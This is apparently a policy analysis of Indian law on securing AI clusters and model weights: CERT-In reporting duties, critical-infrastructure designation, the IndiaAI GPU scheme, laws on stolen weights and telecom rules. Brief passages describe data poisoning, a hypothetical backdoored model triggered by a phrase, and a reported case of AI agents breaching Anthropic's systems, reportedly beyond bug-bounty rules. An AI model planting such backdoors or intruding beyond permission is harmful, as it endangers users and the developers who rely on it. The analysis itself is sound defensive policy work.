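The Act defines a computer resource as a "computer, computer system, computer network, data, computer database or software". AI servers, storage and the links between them clearly qualify. Model weights are data, and training code is software. The government could therefore protect the weights themselves, wherever the developer keeps them, which a capacity threshold for buildings cannot do.

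Power and cooling equipment fits poorly within the definition of a computer, which extends to connected facilities for input, output, processing, storage and communication. A transformer or a chiller does none of these things. But the electronics that control a chiller are computers, and an attacker could use them to overheat the cluster. NCIIPC's guidelines also refer to "Operation Technology", meaning the systems that run industrial equipment. So the government could probably designate the cooling controls, and make hacking them a serious crime, without bringing the chiller itself under section 70.

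The 2018 Rules partly address this. An operator must tell NCIIPC what its protected system depends on, and must put security terms in its contracts with service providers, a category broad enough to include a colocation landlord. A developer renting space could use such a contract to demand better protection for the generators. But the landlord would owe that duty to its tenant, and a tenant with little bargaining power might not get the landlord to agree to it.

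The "debilitating impact" test is a bigger difficulty. If an attacker stopped a training run for two weeks, the developer would lose time and money, then restart from the last saved copy. The half-trained model has no customers, processes no payments and supports no hospital, so it would score close to zero on most of NCIIPC's measures. A run that the armed forces urgently needed might qualify on national security grounds, but an ordinary commercial run almost certainly would not, however much power it used.

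The case for designation is stronger for a finished model that people rely on. If hospitals across several states used one model to read scans, an outage could threaten public health within hours. The government might designate the model's servers directly, or treat them as a dependency of a hospital system it had already designated. Either way, the servers would be protected only after the country had come to depend on the model, but a thief might want the weights as soon as training ended.

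The statutory test may also exclude theft, because it concerns only the "incapacitation or destruction" of a computer resource. Copying a model's weights neither incapacitates nor destroys the original, which keeps working. On a strict reading, the government therefore could not designate a weights store as a protected system merely because stealing the weights would help a hostile state.

The government does not seem to read the test that strictly. India postponed its 2021 census for years, so losing the census portal for a few days would hardly debilitate the country. Officials have said the designation is needed to keep personal data secure, which suggests that confidentiality counts in practice. By the same reasoning, a ministry could designate a store of especially dangerous model weights. But a private developer could challenge that decision in court and would have a respectable argument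 based on the wording of the Act.

Commercial clusters also have many outside users. The bank and customs notices authorise employees, contractors who need access and, case by case, others such as auditors and officials. A cloud provider that rents chips to hundreds of companies would have to fit its customers into the "stakeholder" category or ask for a wider notice. Different wording could probably solve this problem. The census notice, for example, covers a portal that any household can use and does not list authorised users.

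### Finding out what the government has designated

India Code's list of notices under the Act runs to March 2024 and includes no commercial AI cluster. The Department of Financial Services' list is more recent but covers only financial bodies. The later notices for customs and Delhi airport do not concern AI clusters either.

These lists are incomplete. India Code omits two notices that the government issued, the central bank's notice of 2020 and the census notice of 2022. A customer who wants to know whether a data centre contains a protected system therefore has to search the gazette itself, often without knowing which ministry would have signed the notice or whose name it would carry.

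Even a perfect search would miss any CII that the government declared only by office memorandum. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of the country's most important computers would help an attacker. But a bank choosing where to run an AI model may be unable to tell from public records whether NCIIPC supervises the cluster, and would then have to ask the operator.

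## The duties India places on every data centre and cloud provider

A private AI data centre owes legal duties to CERT-In, India's incident-response agency, even if no ministry has designated it. Section 70B of the Information Technology Act allows CERT-In to demand information from service providers, data centres, companies and "any other person", and to give them directions. CERT-In used that power on 28 April 2022 to issue its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), and most of the duties began 60 days later.

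The Directions have no size threshold, so a start-up with three racks must report a break-in on the same terms as the owner of a 200 MW campus. The landlord, the cloud provider and the model developer must all comply, which spared the government from having to decide which of them was responsible for security. Foreign companies that serve users in India must also comply and appoint a contact person, according to CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022). Private individuals are exempt.

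The duties mostly concern reporting incidents and keeping evidence. An operator could meet all of them without encrypting its model weights, vetting its staff or fencing its generators.

### Which incidents operators must report

The Directions list 20 types of incident. Several could easily affect an AI cluster, including unauthorised access, data breaches, attacks on cloud systems and attacks on the industrial controls that run equipment such as chillers. The last type specifically covers attacks and "malicious/ suspicious activities" affecting systems related to artificial intelligence and machine learning.

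CERT-In's FAQs illustrate the AI item with attackers who use deceptive data to make a model malfunction, which would include poisoning its training data. The example does not mention theft, but CERT-In explains "data breach" as including the theft of trade secrets and intellectual property. A developer whose weights have been stolen must therefore report the theft, even if a court reads the AI item narrowly.

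Operators must report suspected incidents as well as proven ones. They do not have to report a flaw in their software if there is no sign that anyone has exploited it.

The list of reportable incidents mostly excludes physical damage. If a drone set fire to a data centre in Mumbai, or a chiller failed in a heatwave, the operator would probably have nothing to report under the Directions, because these are not cyber incidents. The operator would have to report the chiller failure if a hacker had caused it.

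An operator must report an incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it or being told about it. It can send what it knows by then and add the rest later. CERT-In says the six-hour limit is for data breaches and leaks, severe attacks on public information infrastructure, large-scale or frequent intrusions, and incidents that affect human safety. The Directions themselves apply the limit to every type of incident they list, so a cautious operator would report all of them within six hours.

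An operator that does not notice an incident has no deadline for reporting it. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reports that, in October 2026, CERT-In said most of the companies targeted by AI models and agents did not know their networks had been breached. CERT-In tells organisations to deploy suitable controls for detecting intruders, but the Directions set no standard for those controls. The rules for protected systems are stricter in this respect because they require a security operations centre.

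### Logs, clocks and customer records

Operators must keep logs of all their computer systems for a rolling 180 days and give them to CERT-In when they report an incident or on request. For an AI cluster, this includes records of who used the scheduler and who accessed the storage that holds the model weights. CERT-In wants operators to log successful events as well as failed ones, which is sensible because a thief's login with a stolen password looks like an ordinary one.

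Keeping logs for six months may not be enough to trace the most patient attackers. If an intruder entered the network in January and copied a model's weights in September, the operator might already have lawfully deleted the January logs. Investigators would know what was taken but might not be able to find out how the intruder got in.

CERT-In's rules are unclear about where operators must store their logs. The Directions say "within the Indian jurisdiction". CERT-In's FAQs first allow storage abroad if the operator can produce the logs within a reasonable time, but then say that providers serving users in India must keep them in Indian jurisdiction. Keeping a copy in India satisfies both answers.

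The clocks on all these systems must agree with the time servers of two government bodies, the National Informatics Centre and the National Physical Laboratory. Otherwise investigators would struggle to put events from several companies' logs in order. Operators with systems in several countries can use another accurate source, as long as it does not deviate from the official one. Nobody has to set their machines to Indian Standard Time.

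Data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private servers must also keep records about their customers for at least five years after the customer leaves. They must record:

- the customer's validated name, address and contact numbers
- the dates and the purpose of the hire
- the internet addresses the customer used, and the email address, internet address and time at registration
- the customer's "ownership pattern", which CERT-In explains as its legal form and brief details of its key managers

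These records could help the government discover who rented a particular AI cluster, even years later. But each company records only its own customers, so a data centre's records may name only a cloud provider, and an investigator would then have to ask that provider for the developer's name. The stated purpose is only as informative as the customer makes it, and the required records do not include the amount of computing power. A customer who rents ten chips to sort photographs and one who rents ten thousand to train a leading model could both write "machine learning".

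### The penalty, and industry's objections

Failing to comply with a CERT-In direction, or to supply information it has requested, is a crime. The maximum fine was originally 100,000 rupees. Parliament raised it to 10 million rupees (one crore, or roughly $100,000) in 2023, according to King Stubb & Kasiva's *Jan Vishwas Act Amends Provisions Of The IT Act* (2024). The amendment seems to have changed only the amount, so courts would still be able to impose up to a year in prison, either instead of the fine or in addition to it.

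Somewhat oddly, a company that hides a break-in at an ordinary data centre risks a fine one hundred times the maximum penalty for neglecting the security rules at a protected system. The threat is milder in practice, because CERT-In says it will use the power reasonably and only when the failure is deliberate. Managers are unlikely to be taken to court if, for example, their company reports after nine hours because its night shift was overwhelmed.

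Critics objected to the Directions as soon as they appeared. In *India new and onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations*, the law firm Linklaters considered the six-hour limit very onerous. CERT-In accepts an incomplete first report, which addresses much of this complaint. A company can usually report a break-in within six hours, even if it needs weeks to find out what the intruder did.

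Singh (2022), writing for the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, argued that the duties on clocks and logs were too broad and could have serious consequences for the internet. CERT-In had already softened both duties in its FAQs by accepting other time sources and, in one answer, logs stored abroad. PIB (2022) announced on 28 June that companies would also have until 25 September to comply with one of the costlier duties, validating customers' details.

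The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, asked CERT-In to withdraw the Directions, partly because it feared they would help the state monitor people (*CERT-In guidelines on cybersecurity*). CERT-In replied that it would request information case by case, after an incident, and did not envisage a continuous flow of data. But the Directions allow it to demand information in "near real-time", and also for "protective and preventive actions", so the limits on surveillance depend largely on the agency's restraint. AI companies also have trade secrets to worry about, since detailed logs can reveal how they train their models.

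The Internet Freedom Foundation also complained that there had been no public consultation. CERT-In says it consulted industry and government bodies and held a stakeholder consultation on the draft in March 2022. Both accounts can be true, because CERT-In could have consulted selected organisations without inviting the public to comment.

Most of these concessions appear only in the FAQs, which CERT-In describes as "not a legal document". The legal publisher Conventus Law warned that officials might not apply them uniformly, and suggested requiring companies to report only incidents above a certain level of impact. Putting the concessions into the Directions would take CERT-In little effort and would let operators rely on them in court.

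### Which of CERT-In's guidance binds

Under Section 70B, CERT-In can issue both directions and guidelines, but the criminal penalty applies only to breaching a direction or refusing to supply information. Since 2025, CERT-In has published a good deal of guidance relevant to AI, some of it worded as commands.

CERT-In's *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025) call for an audit at least once a year and after every major change to an organisation's systems. The audits they cover include physical security tests and audits of AI systems. An AI audit checks things such as the integrity of the data and how well the system resists manipulation. If the organisation decides not to fix a weakness the auditor found, its head must personally authorise that decision.

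CERT-In describes the guidelines as "binding" on the auditors it has approved and on "auditee entities covered under the relevant provisions". It can easily enforce them against auditors, whom it can put on a watch list, suspend or remove from its approved list. It is less clear that the guidelines oblige a private AI company to hire an auditor, because they apply to organisations that "are required to or are seeking to" assess their security, and a developer with no regulator may be neither required to do so nor seeking to.

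An audit report is also a target for thieves, because it shows where a company's defences are weak. CERT-In therefore requires auditors to store clients' data only in India, encrypt it on their laptops and wipe it when the project ends. These rules are useful to a company that holds valuable model weights.

CERT-In's *Technical Guidelines on SBOM* (2025) cover bills of materials, which are lists of components. The AI version records details of a model, including its developer, training data, software, hardware, access controls and known vulnerabilities. If researchers discover that a popular dataset is poisoned, an organisation with good lists can quickly identify which of its models used it.

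CERT-In says that suppliers "must" provide such a list with AI systems for government, public sector and essential services organisations. The law firm AZB & Partners, in *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025), nevertheless reads the framework as voluntary and not legally binding. That seems right for a company selling to private customers. But CERT-In recommends that ministries require the list in their contracts, and a supplier that signed such a contract would have to provide it.

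In its guidelines, CERT-In suggests including the model weights in the list, along with scripts and configuration settings, to help others reproduce a model's results. This is harmless if the weights are already public. A developer with secret weights would be safer leaving them out, even though CERT-In advises encrypting the list and controlling access to it.

CERT-In has also responded to attackers' use of AI. Its defensive blueprint of 25 May 2026 covers measures such as security monitoring and supply-chain checks, which organisations are only "encouraged" to adopt (CERT-In, 2026).

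CERT-In's latest guidelines, issued on 4 November 2026, call for companies' AI systems to be sorted into four risk tiers, from low to critical, and to undergo security audits across nine areas, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). Start-ups with high-risk or critical systems are not exempt. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) notes that the document does not give its legal basis, when it applies or what happens to those who ignore it. The 2022 Directions already require companies to report incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. The tiers and the nine audit areas are new, and CERT-In probably could not punish a company for ignoring them.

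### When the data is personal

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, protects information about identifiable people. Its main duties fall on the "data fiduciary", whoever decides why and how to process the data. A hospital that rents an AI cluster to analyse scans would be the fiduciary, and the cloud company would normally be its processor. The hospital remains responsible for what the cloud company does with the data, so its contract has to require adequate protection.

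The fiduciary must take reasonable security safeguards. Under the rules the government notified in November 2025, these include measures such as encryption, access controls, backups and logs kept for a year, twice CERT-In's minimum. After a breach, the fiduciary must inform the Data Protection Board and every affected person without delay, and send the Board a fuller report within 72 hours of learning of it.

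The Act's definition of a breach includes accidental loss of access to personal data, so a fire that destroyed the only copy of a hospital's records could count as one. Unlike the CERT-In Directions, the Act therefore gives the hospital a reason to keep a backup at another site.

Organisations that fail to take reasonable safeguards face a penalty of up to 2.5 billion rupees (roughly $25 million). That is 250 times the maximum fine under section 70B, and large enough to influence a security budget. The security and breach duties begin in May 2027, because the November 2025 timetable gave organisations 18 months to prepare. Until then, people can still claim compensation under section 43A of the Information Technology Act from companies that negligently handle sensitive personal data.

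The Act does little to protect an AI company's most valuable secrets, such as model weights, training code and chip designs, because confidentiality alone does not make them personal data. But a developer that trained a model on patients' records should check whether the model can reproduce any of them, since models sometimes memorise parts of their training data.

### Standards and government clouds

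India also notified advisory standards for data centres and cloud services in February 2026. Private data centres are not legally required to follow them, but operators can use them to plan a site and customers can write them into contracts.

Cloud companies that want government work face stricter terms. MeitY keeps a list of approved cloud services that departments can buy, and its testing arm, the Standardisation Testing and Quality Certification Directorate, audits the providers. Among other conditions, providers must keep government data in India. A provider that fails to meet the terms can lose access to a very large customer, which may worry it more than a fine would. These terms protect the services that government buys, but not necessarily the same company's commercial cloud.

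### A stolen weights file, hour by hour

Suppose a developer trains a model on a cloud provider's cluster in a rented data centre. None of it is a protected system. At 02:00 an intruder with a stolen password gets into the cluster's scheduler and starts copying a one-terabyte weights file that contains no personal data. The copy takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

| Time | What happens | Position under the 2022 Directions |
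|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The intruder reaches the scheduler | Nobody has noticed, so the clock has not started |
| 02:13 | The copy is complete | The clock still has not started |
| 05:00 | An engineer at the cloud provider spots the strange login | The provider's six hours begin |
| 07:00 | The provider tells the developer | The developer's six hours begin |
| 11:00 | The provider is still checking the logs | The provider's deadline to report to CERT-In |
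| 13:00 | The developer confirms that the weights are gone | The developer's deadline to report to CERT-In |

The provider should report without waiting to prove the theft, because at 05:00 it already suspects unauthorised access, which is on the list. It can describe the missing file in a later message. The two companies also cannot agree that only one of them will report, because CERT-In says that any entity that notices an incident must report it and cannot transfer the duty. On a literal reading, even the landlord, whose own computers were untouched, would have to report within six hours of being told about the theft.

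The Directions require the provider to report the intrusion to the government, but they do not require its 07:00 call to the developer whose weights were taken. A developer that wants to hear quickly needs a contract that sets a deadline much shorter than six hours, because some stolen credentials may still work and it may want to shut down other clusters that use them.

These general rules do not require a report of the theft to NCIIPC, because nobody has designated the cluster. They also do not require a report to the Data Protection Board or the model's users, because the file contains no personal data. The Directions do not require a call to the police or a public announcement either. A sector regulator, a customer's contract or the terms of a government subsidy might require more.

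By 11:00 the thief has had the file for nearly nine hours, and reporting the theft will not get it back. CERT-In might still use the report to warn other operators about the method of attack, and it could order the provider to preserve evidence or block the intruder's access.

Suppose the intruder also copied a folder of users' conversations with the model, and the theft happened after May 2027. If the developer was the fiduciary for those conversations, it would have to inform the Board and each affected user without delay, then send the Board a fuller report within 72 hours of learning that the folder had been copied. The public might still never learn that the model itself had been stolen.

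## India's subsidised GPU clusters and the models trained on them

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's main AI programme, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1 billion). Part of the budget subsidises time on AI chips for Indian researchers and companies. Private suppliers rent out the chips by the hour, and the government pays a share of the bill. The government can write security terms into its contracts with the suppliers, which gives it a way to protect AI clusters without designating them or passing a new law.

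### How the scheme supplies computing time

In August 2024, IndiaAI, the unit under MeitY that runs the mission, invited suppliers to bid. IndiaAI's *Inviting Applications for Empanelment of Agencies for providing AI Services on Cloud* (2024) set a contract length of 36 months, which the parties can extend. A successful bidder is "empanelled", meaning it joins a list of approved suppliers and offers its chips at an agreed price, but it is not guaranteed an order. According to NDTV, the tender committed IndiaAI to paying only the subsidised share of the time approved users consume.

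The original target was 10,000 GPUs. Suppliers had offered 14,517 by March 2025, according to a government answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. PIB's *India's AI Moment* (2026) put the total at 38,000 in February 2026, with another 20,000 due within weeks. An undated IndiaAI list gives 45,081 chips from 14 suppliers. Excluding the 6,748 designed by Amazon and Google leaves 38,333, so the list and the PIB total may describe much the same pool. The list shows what suppliers have offered, and some of the chips may not be running yet.

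| Supplier | Chips offered | Main types |
|---|---|---|
| Yotta Data Services | 17,408 | Nvidia H100 and B200 |
| Ishan Infotech, through Google Cloud | 5,552 | Google Trillium |
| Locuz Enterprise Solutions | 4,400 | Nvidia H100 and H200 |
| Sify Digital Services, through Google Cloud | 3,504 | Nvidia H200 and L4, Google Trillium |
| E2E Networks | 3,401 | Nvidia H200 |
| Nine others | 10,816 | Mixed |

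Yotta alone offers nearly two-fifths of the chips, so a fire or a serious break-in there could set back a large part of the programme.

The lowest bids average about 115 rupees (a little over $1) per GPU-hour, and an Nvidia H100 costs around 140 rupees an hour. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science reports that a subsidy of up to 40% can bring the price of the cheaper chips down to about 70 rupees. The centre found that large foreign cloud companies charge $3.67 to $4.10 an hour for the A100, an older Nvidia chip.

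Students, researchers, start-ups, small businesses and government bodies can apply. They prove their identity through a government login, then submit a project proposal and an estimated bill. A senior researcher who wants no subsidy automatically gets up to 5,000 GPU-hours if chips are available, enough to run 50 GPUs for about four days. A committee reviews larger requests and all requests for a subsidy. It considers the project's clarity, national importance and social benefit, and the team's experience, but the published criteria do not include the applicant's ability to protect the finished model.

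The application process does tell the government who is using the chips and why, in more detail than CERT-In's customer records do.

A senior official told Business Standard that Indian demand for the scheme's GPUs is too low, so the government is likely to encourage suppliers to sell time on them to customers anywhere in the world (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). A publicly supported model might then train on the same cluster as a foreign company's, which would make it more important to keep customers separate from each other.

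In the latest bidding round, the government also plans to buy five years of time on 10,000 more GPUs and distribute it to applicants itself. Bidders had complained about short contracts, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*. A five-year purchase would give suppliers steadier income and the government more leverage to ask for strong security.

### The scheme's security terms

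The 2024 tender required suppliers to provide all their AI services from data centres in India, according to Entrepreneur India's *1,000 GPUs To Be Procured Under IndiaAI Mission*. Data that users upload "should not be sent outside the sovereign territory of India", even in encrypted form. Only Indian companies could bid.

Keeping data in India makes it easier for Indian courts and investigators to reach, but does little to stop a thief who can connect from abroad. The quoted wording also fits model weights poorly, because the cluster produces them from training data that a user uploads. A supplier would be unwise to rely on that distinction, and a future contract could remove the doubt by naming model weights.

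According to IndiaAI's computing portal, suppliers accept connections only from approved internet addresses, require a second proof of identity besides a password, limit each user to the functions their role requires, and undergo regular audits. The first two measures would make a stolen password much harder to use. They would do less against someone who had taken over an engineer's approved laptop, and they do not restrain a supplier's own administrators, who don't need to go through the user login.

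The portal does not name a security certificate that suppliers must hold, or say who carries out the audits or whether users can see the results. By contrast, the tender set exact deadlines for providing computing time. Suppliers had to meet requests for up to 100 hours immediately, and larger ones within two days or a week.

A developer with valuable weights would need its agreement with the supplier to cover several other points:

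- **Separation of customers.** Another customer on the cluster should not be able to read the developer's storage or the memory of its chips. The safest arrangement is to reserve whole servers for one customer.
- **Staff access.** The supplier's administrators should need approval to open the developer's files, and the system should log each time they do.
- **Notice of incidents.** The supplier should warn the developer of a break-in within, say, an hour, since CERT-In's rules do not require this.
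- **Deletion.** When the project ends, the supplier should erase saved copies of the half-trained model as well as the final file, and confirm in writing that it has done so.
- **Remedies.** The agreement should say what the supplier owes if it loses the weights. A refund of the rental fee would be small compared with the value of a leading model.

A company spending billions of rupees can negotiate all of this, but a doctoral student with 2,000 GPU-hours probably has to accept the supplier's standard terms. IndiaAI could help small users by including minimum terms on these points in every supplier's contract.

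### Clusters that the contracts miss

The IndiaAI agreement binds only the companies that sign it, and some of them do not run the servers they offer. Ishan Infotech and Sify offer a fifth of the listed chips through Google Cloud. Unless Google is also a party to the agreement, the bidder has to include the security terms in its own contract with Google. The same applies to a supplier that rents its data hall and depends on the landlord for fire protection.

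Many other clusters are outside the scheme. The engineering company Larsen & Toubro is not on IndiaAI's list, though Nvidia says the company is expanding to 30 MW in Chennai and building a 40 MW site in Mumbai for AI. E2E Networks is on the list, but the Nvidia Blackwell chips in its new cluster, in a Larsen & Toubro data centre, do not appear among those it has offered. IndiaAI's terms would not normally apply to a private customer using that cluster.

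Public bodies have also arranged their own AI computing. Gujarat started a service in September 2026 that gives state departments, institutions and selected start-ups access to shared GPUs, according to IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026). The Reserve Bank of India (2026) sought bids for an AI cloud in its own data centres. Both can set strict terms, but each has to write its own.

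The most sensitive government work may also go elsewhere. *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025), a white paper from the office of the government's principal scientific adviser, reports that the mission is building a secure cluster of 3,000 GPUs for "sovereign and strategic applications". That cluster is a better candidate for protected-system status than any commercial one, because its users' work would help it meet the test of national importance.

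### Sarvam's weights, from training to release

Sarvam AI, an Indian start-up, received the largest allocation of chips among the first companies the mission chose to build general-purpose models. It got 4,096 H100s from Yotta, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. The government covered 987 million rupees of the project's 2.47 billion rupee cost, or about 40%. By July 2026 the mission was supporting 20 model proposals, including Sarvam models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights), according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

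A cluster saves copies of the weights during training, and these would normally be stored close to the chips. Yotta would therefore look after the machines that hold them, while Sarvam would decide which of its own staff could log in. Either company could lose the weights even if the other made no mistake.

At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the finished model's 105 billion parameters take up 210 gigabytes. That is small enough to fit easily on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in under three minutes.

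Sarvam most likely owns its weights, unless its agreement with the government gives the state some of the rights. A subsidy does not by itself make the government an owner, and the scheme does not require users to share their models, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026). Jain reports that the mission's support for eight model start-ups would be 40% grant and 60% equity. That would make the government a shareholder, but shareholders do not own a company's assets.

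It is harder to say who must guard the weights before release. No general Indian law seems to require a private developer to keep its own weights secret, whereas the European Union imposes cybersecurity duties on developers of the most capable models. If Sarvam stored them carelessly, it would mainly harm itself and perhaps breach its agreement with the government. If Yotta were careless, Sarvam would have to rely on its contract with Yotta. The public has paid for part of the work, so the government has good reason to make secure storage a condition of the subsidy.

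If the developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run the model, so a thief gains nothing by copying them. A theft shortly before publication would also do limited damage, although the thief might get an early version that had not been through safety training. The developer may still have other secrets to protect, such as its training code or its next model.

Published model weights still need protection from tampering. An attacker who gets into the developer's account on a download site could replace the weights with a version that gives wrong medical advice whenever a certain phrase appears. A hospital that downloads this version would have little chance of finding the change through testing, because the model behaves normally the rest of the time.

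The usual defence is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole file. Changing even one number in the weights changes the hash, so the hospital can compute the hash of its copy and compare it with the one the developer published. An attacker who controls the download page could replace the published hash as well, so the developer should sign it with a secret digital key kept on another system.

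Signing the weights works only if they were sound when the developer signed them. If someone had poisoned the training data months earlier, the harmful model would still carry a valid signature. A cluster that trains open models therefore needs good controls on who can change files, even if the files don't need to be kept secret.

Developers can publish models through AIKosh, the government's repository of datasets and models, where users may reuse and adapt them within the terms of each licence. AIKosh held 251 models by December 2025, according to Jain. Adapting an open model is normally lawful, and developers often publish models for that purpose. The danger is that someone may pass off an altered copy as the original.

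### Which Indian laws reach stolen weights

The main computer offence covers the theft of unreleased weights quite well. Under section 43 of the Information Technology Act, a person who copies data from a computer without permission from the computer's owner or whoever is in charge of it must pay compensation. Section 66 makes this a crime if the person acts "dishonestly or fraudulently", punishable by up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 500,000 rupees, or both. Weights are data, so the offence clearly covers a hacker who copies them to sell.

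Section 43 also covers some insider conduct that section 70 does not. An employee may have permission to use the weights but not to take a copy home, and section 43 treats copying as a separate act. The employee might argue that the job routinely involved copying files between machines. A developer can weaken that defence by stating in writing which copies its staff may make.

Someone who buys the stolen file could be charged under section 66B, which punishes anyone who dishonestly receives a "stolen computer resource". A computer resource includes data such as weights, but a defence lawyer could argue that nobody stole the weights, because the developer still has them.

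The Act applies to offences committed abroad if they involve a computer in India, but Indian police need another country's help to arrest anyone abroad, and a state that ordered the theft is unlikely to give it. The heaviest penalty, life imprisonment for cyberterrorism under section 66F, can apply to taking data that the government has restricted for national security reasons, which would not normally include a start-up's weights.

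Confidentiality law can help more quickly, because a court can order a former employee or a competitor to stop using the weights before a trial takes place. India has traditionally protected trade secrets through contracts and court decisions rather than a dedicated statute. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended such a statute in March 2024. Currently, a developer has to show that the information was confidential and that the other person had a duty to keep it confidential. That duty is easy to show for an employee who signed a confidentiality agreement. The case is harder against a stranger who downloads the file from a public website a month after the leak, because the weights may no longer be secret enough for a court to protect.

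Copyright is weaker protection for weights than for training code. Indian law protects computer programs as literary works, and people write training code much as they write any other program, but weights are calculated automatically. A developer could argue that its engineers used skill and judgement in choosing the data and settings, or that the weights are a computer-generated work that belongs to whoever caused its creation. A defendant accused of stealing the weights would answer that nobody chose any of the 105 billion numbers. Until Indian courts decide whether copyright covers weights, relying on it alone would be risky.

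India requires a licence to export the goods, software and technology on its SCOMET list, which covers items with military as well as civilian uses. The list largely follows international agreements that cover specified equipment and technology and have no separate category for the weights of general-purpose models. A model built for a listed military purpose might need a licence, but an ordinary language model probably would not. Even a broader list would do little to prevent theft, because it would mainly restrain companies that obey the law.

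The law on stolen weights is therefore better at punishing a known thief in India than at preventing theft or recovering a secret. It also focuses on people who take the weights file and gives developers little direct instruction on how to protect it.

### Two incidents in October 2026

An American case shows how an attacker could target a developer without going near its training cluster. On 9 October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights.

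If the accusation is true, the recordings could have been valuable to a competitor even without the weights. Executives discuss which training methods work, when a model will be ready and where the company is short of chips, and a competitor could use some of that information.

The same month, a security start-up called Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral said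 it had followed research standards.

Anthropic's defences around its weights may have worked as intended, since the agents did not reach the weights. But access to business systems can help an attacker get closer to them. Staff sometimes paste passwords into messages, and a foreign intelligence service could use salary records to learn who works on what and who might need money.

IndiaAI's four access measures would not have prevented either incident, because they protect only the login to a rented cluster. A subsidised start-up would also need to check its meeting rooms, its staff and the office software it buys.

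Indian law would treat the two cases differently. A device that only records conversation does not copy data from the developer's computers, so sections 43 and 66 would be a poor fit, and the developer would have to rely mainly on confidentiality. An intrusion like Cathedral's could lead to a claim for compensation under section 43, whatever its purpose. A criminal case under section 66 would depend on whether the researchers had acted dishonestly or fraudulently.

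### The AI Governance Guidelines

MeitY published the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They favour relying on existing laws over passing a new AI Act at this stage, according to the law firm JSA (2025), and call for a way of assessing risk based on evidence of harm in India. A government document from PIB lists "Safety, Resilience and Sustainability" among the principles.

The more specific security advice is about suppliers. Chambers says that, under the Guidelines, organisations should check the datasets, ready-made models, cloud companies and outside developers they rely on. This is sensible, and would include asking an IndiaAI supplier about staff access and deletion. Cathedral's route into Anthropic suggests that developers should check their office software just as carefully.

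The Guidelines are voluntary, however. Mondaq's *Why India's New AI Guidelines Matter to Every Business* predicts that regulators, courts and industry bodies will increasingly treat them as mandatory. A court might well consult them when deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care of someone else's data. But nobody can fine a developer merely for ignoring them, and they give its customers no right to inspect its defences.

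The government could make parts of them binding through the contracts it already signs. The 2024 tender set terms of 36 months, so the earliest suppliers will probably not need new agreements until about 2028. The five-year purchase of time on 10,000 GPUs offers an earlier opportunity. IndiaAI could require each new supplier to keep customers' weights separate and to tell customers quickly about break-ins. It could also require each subsidised developer to control who copies the finished model's weights.

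## India's security rules for telecoms, power and securities markets

Telecoms companies and stockbrokers in India already follow security rules written for their own industries, and new regulations for large power plants take effect in April 2027. India has no equivalent rules for AI developers. Some of the industry rules also affect data centres, because a bank, broker or telecoms company that rents space in one needs the operator's help to comply.

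### Telecoms: inspections and permission to upgrade

The Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Critical Telecommunication Infrastructure) Rules, 2024* apply to a network, or part of one, only after the central government has notified it as critical. The government must first conclude that a disruption would have a "debilitating impact" on the country, which is much the same test as for CII. Telecoms companies must also describe their networks and services to the government through an official portal, so officials know which systems they could designate. Owners of AI clusters have no general duty to file similar information.

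An operator with a designated network must use equipment, software and spare parts that meet government security standards, and must let officials inspect the hardware, software and data. It must also:

- keep logs for at least two years, about four times as long as CERT-In requires
- have a process for verifying everyone who has access
- keep supply-chain records for as long as the network is in use
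- analyse its risks every year, or as often as the government directs
- get written approval for any place abroad from which engineers will log in to make repairs

Operators normally need permission for upgrades. The operator applies with its test reports, and the government has 14 days to approve or reject the upgrade, ask questions, or order more tests. If the government does not respond, the operator can go ahead. If it asks questions or orders tests, a new 14-day period starts once the operator has responded, so approval could take much longer than two weeks. An operator dealing with a security incident can upgrade immediately and report it within 24 hours, and routine software updates need no application. If an operator ran an AI model on a designated network, installing new chips would probably require permission. It is less clear whether a retrained model would count as a routine update.

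A second set of rules, the Telecom Cyber Security Rules, covers telecoms companies even if they have not been designated. India Code's *The Telecommunications Act, 2023* (2023) dates these rules to 21 November 2024, one day before the critical infrastructure rules. Companies must report an incident within six hours of becoming aware of it and give more details within 24 hours, according to Telecom Live's *DoT notifies cybersecurity rules, sets 6-hour timeline to report incidents*.

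For designated networks, the six-hour reporting deadline runs from the "occurrence" of the incident. Suppose an intruder gets in at 1 am and the night shift notices at 6 am. Under CERT-In's general rules, the company has until noon to report, or until 7 am if its network is designated. If the night shift had noticed at 8 am, the report for a designated network would already have been late. Officials may not enforce the deadline that literally, but the wording gives an operator a strong reason to invest in detection, which the CERT-In rules do not.

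The department also requires security testing and certification for some equipment sold, imported or used in India, including internet routers, as Chambers explains. A data centre that buys such a router therefore gets a tested one, whoever its tenants are. Chambers's examples are all ordinary network equipment, so the scheme probably does not cover AI chips.

### Power: from guidelines to regulations

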